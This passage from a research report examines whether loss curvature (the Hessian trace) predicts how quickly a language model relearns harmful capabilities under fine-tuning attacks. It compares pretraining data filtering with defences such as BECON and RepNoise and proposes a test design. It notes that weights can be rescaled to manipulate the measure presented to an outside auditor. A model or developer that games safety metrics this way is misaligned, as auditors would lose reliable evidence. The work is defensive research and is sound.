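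An attacker can multiply the two matrices in each of these pairs together and split the product evenly again, whatever the developer did to them. A developer could do the same to every checkpoint before measuring the trace. This would give a plain trace of 4 in every row of the table, but it would not remove the ambiguity in the rest of the network.

A measure that ignores such rewriting also has a drawback, because the rewriting can change how fast an attack works. Rosati and colleagues prove that if a guarantee sets the same minimum number of relearning steps for every equivalent version of a model, that minimum can't exceed the number of steps needed for the version that relearns fastest. A guarantee based on a fully adjusted trace would have to hold for that version.

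### Comparing checkpoints from one recipe

The other reply is to compare only checkpoints trained with the same architecture, initial weight scale, training algorithm and learning-rate schedule. Their layers should then end up with similar scales, so differences in the trace are more likely to reflect what the models have learned.

An experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues gives this reply some indirect support. They started with a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and trained it further to keep its outputs the same while raising the Hessian trace of its classification loss. They tried 29 weightings of these two aims and three learning rates.

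No run reached a much higher trace while preserving the original function. The outputs drifted further from the original ones as the training objective put more emphasis on raising the trace. The same happened when the penalty covered only the first layer, or a random 10% or 50% of the weights. Solutions with a high trace and identical outputs do exist, because multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the other by it can raise the trace without changing the outputs.

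If training aimed at these rescaled solutions doesn't reach them, ordinary training with a fixed recipe probably doesn't either. However, the experiment used one small network and started gradient descent from already trained weights. Different recipes can still produce different scales from the beginning of training.

The researchers instead conclude that a defender who uses optimization to make a model hard to optimize faces the same difficulty as the attacker. Their own defence, which doesn't rely on curvature, replaces parts of the network with much deeper ones that compute nearly the same function but need more memory and time to train.

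The result also makes selecting a model with a high trace seem slightly better than training for one, because the developer doesn't have to create the model. But they can choose only from the range of traces that ordinary training produces. Comparing only models trained with the same recipe narrows that range, because it excludes the changes in training algorithm and learning rate that made the clearest difference to forgetting. The remaining differences come from random starting weights and data order, and may be smaller than the error in the trace estimates.

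### Filtering the pretraining data

The main alternative at the pretraining stage is to change what the model learns. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering out text on biological threats. They had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents, then flagged any pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed.

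The strict filter removed every flagged document. A milder version did the same for most of training, but in the final phase it passed them to a small classifier, which let about half through. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

The filtered and unfiltered models each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier defences applied after pretraining, and they saw no loss of unrelated capabilities.

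Filtering doesn't stop a model from using harmful information in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with harmful information in the prompt.

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues reported that choosing a different but equivalent set of weights for each model can change whether the filtered or the unfiltered model relearns faster. The parameterization objection therefore applies to measured relearning speeds as well as traces. Their attacks were far shorter than 10,000 steps, so the results don't show how the two models would compare in a long attack.

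Even with this doubt, much more direct evidence supports filtering than the trace, because researchers have trained filtered and unfiltered models and attacked both. With filtering, a developer also doesn't have to work out whether more or less harmful text is better.

A developer who had trained several filtered models could use the trace to choose among them. These models would lack the harmful capability, so if their harmful-content losses were equal, the calculation above suggests preferring the one with the smallest trace.

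### A decisive test

A direct test would use many checkpoints with nearly equal general loss and harmful-content loss, because a small gap in starting loss can outweigh a large difference in trace. The test would analyze capable models separately from models that lack the capability, because the trace may predict opposite outcomes in the two groups. Each checkpoint should come from its own training run, since successive snapshots of one run are not independent.

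Before changing any weights, the researchers would measure the harmful and general traces, the length of the harmful gradient, and the curvature of the harmful-content loss in the relevant direction for each model. This is the harmful gradient for models that lack the capability, and the direction of harmless fine-tuning for capable models. A short trial run on each capable model can find the fine-tuning direction, and it should use different data from the main experiment.

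If the gradient is left out, its effect could be wrongly attributed to the trace. Nguyen and colleagues tested the two parts of their BECON defence separately, in the same kind of mathematics test as Antibody. Enlarging the condition number reduced the harmful score from 23.9% to 20.1%, flattening the loss to shorten the harmful gradient reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%. In this setting, the gradient mattered more than the curvature measure.

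Next, the researchers would add several levels of noise to copies of each checkpoint and record each copy's harmful-content loss and test score. They would fine-tune other copies on harmful text and record how long each takes to reach a fixed score.

Testing with one attack is not enough to choose between two models, because the model that resists better early in fine-tuning can do worse later. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone, BECON at first did better than RepNoise, an earlier defence, and then did worse.

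| Passes through the harmful data | Harmful score with BECON | Harmful score with RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 16.3% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 55.8% |

BECON would have ranked far ahead in a test that stopped after 10 passes, but behind in one that stopped after 20. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest a suitable summary, the smallest budget an attack needs to reach a given performance. They include the budget for finding a good learning rate, since an attacker has to do that search too.

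The test should also include copies of the checkpoints with their weights rewritten to change the trace but not the outputs. If relearning speed follows the trace across ordinary checkpoints but not across these copies, the trace is a sign of some other property and is easy to manipulate. It might still help a developer compare their own models, but it wouldn't help an outside auditor who has to rely on weights the developer supplies.

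The number of checkpoints depends on the strength of the relationship. For a correlation r, the usual approximation is

n = 3 + (2.80 / artanh r)²,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent and 2.80 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 checkpoints and one of 0.3 about 85. Controlling for three other measurements, such as the harmful-content loss, the gradient and directional curvature, adds only three checkpoints to each figure.

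Poor estimates of the trace are a bigger problem. If half of the variation in the estimates is measurement error, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as about 0.35, and detecting it takes about 60 checkpoints. Even an observed correlation of 0.5 in 29 checkpoints would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.73. That would be enough to show that a relationship exists, but not whether it is strong enough to use for choosing weights.

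Watts and colleagues did more than 80 pretraining runs with models of up to 150 million weights, so 85 runs of that size are feasible. Models that small probably know too little for WMDP to be informative. The researchers could use a harmless specialist topic as a stand-in, include it in the pretraining data for one group of models, filter it out for the other, and measure the loss on it.

Studying hazardous knowledge itself requires larger models. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained only far enough to reach 50% on the WMDP biology questions. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training one such model takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, and training 29 takes 6.6 × 10²³. Starting all the runs from one partly trained model and varying only the last 50 billion tokens would take much less compute, but the checkpoints would be more alike and their traces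 might hardly differ.

Even a positive result could have only modest practical value. If the trace and the relearning time have a correlation of 0.5 and both roughly follow bell curves, a developer who uses the trace to pick the checkpoint that relearns more slowly will be right about two times in three. Using it to choose the best of five checkpoints increases relearning time by 0.58 standard deviations on average. If relearning takes 60 steps on average with a standard deviation of 15, the developer would have to train five models to gain about nine steps.
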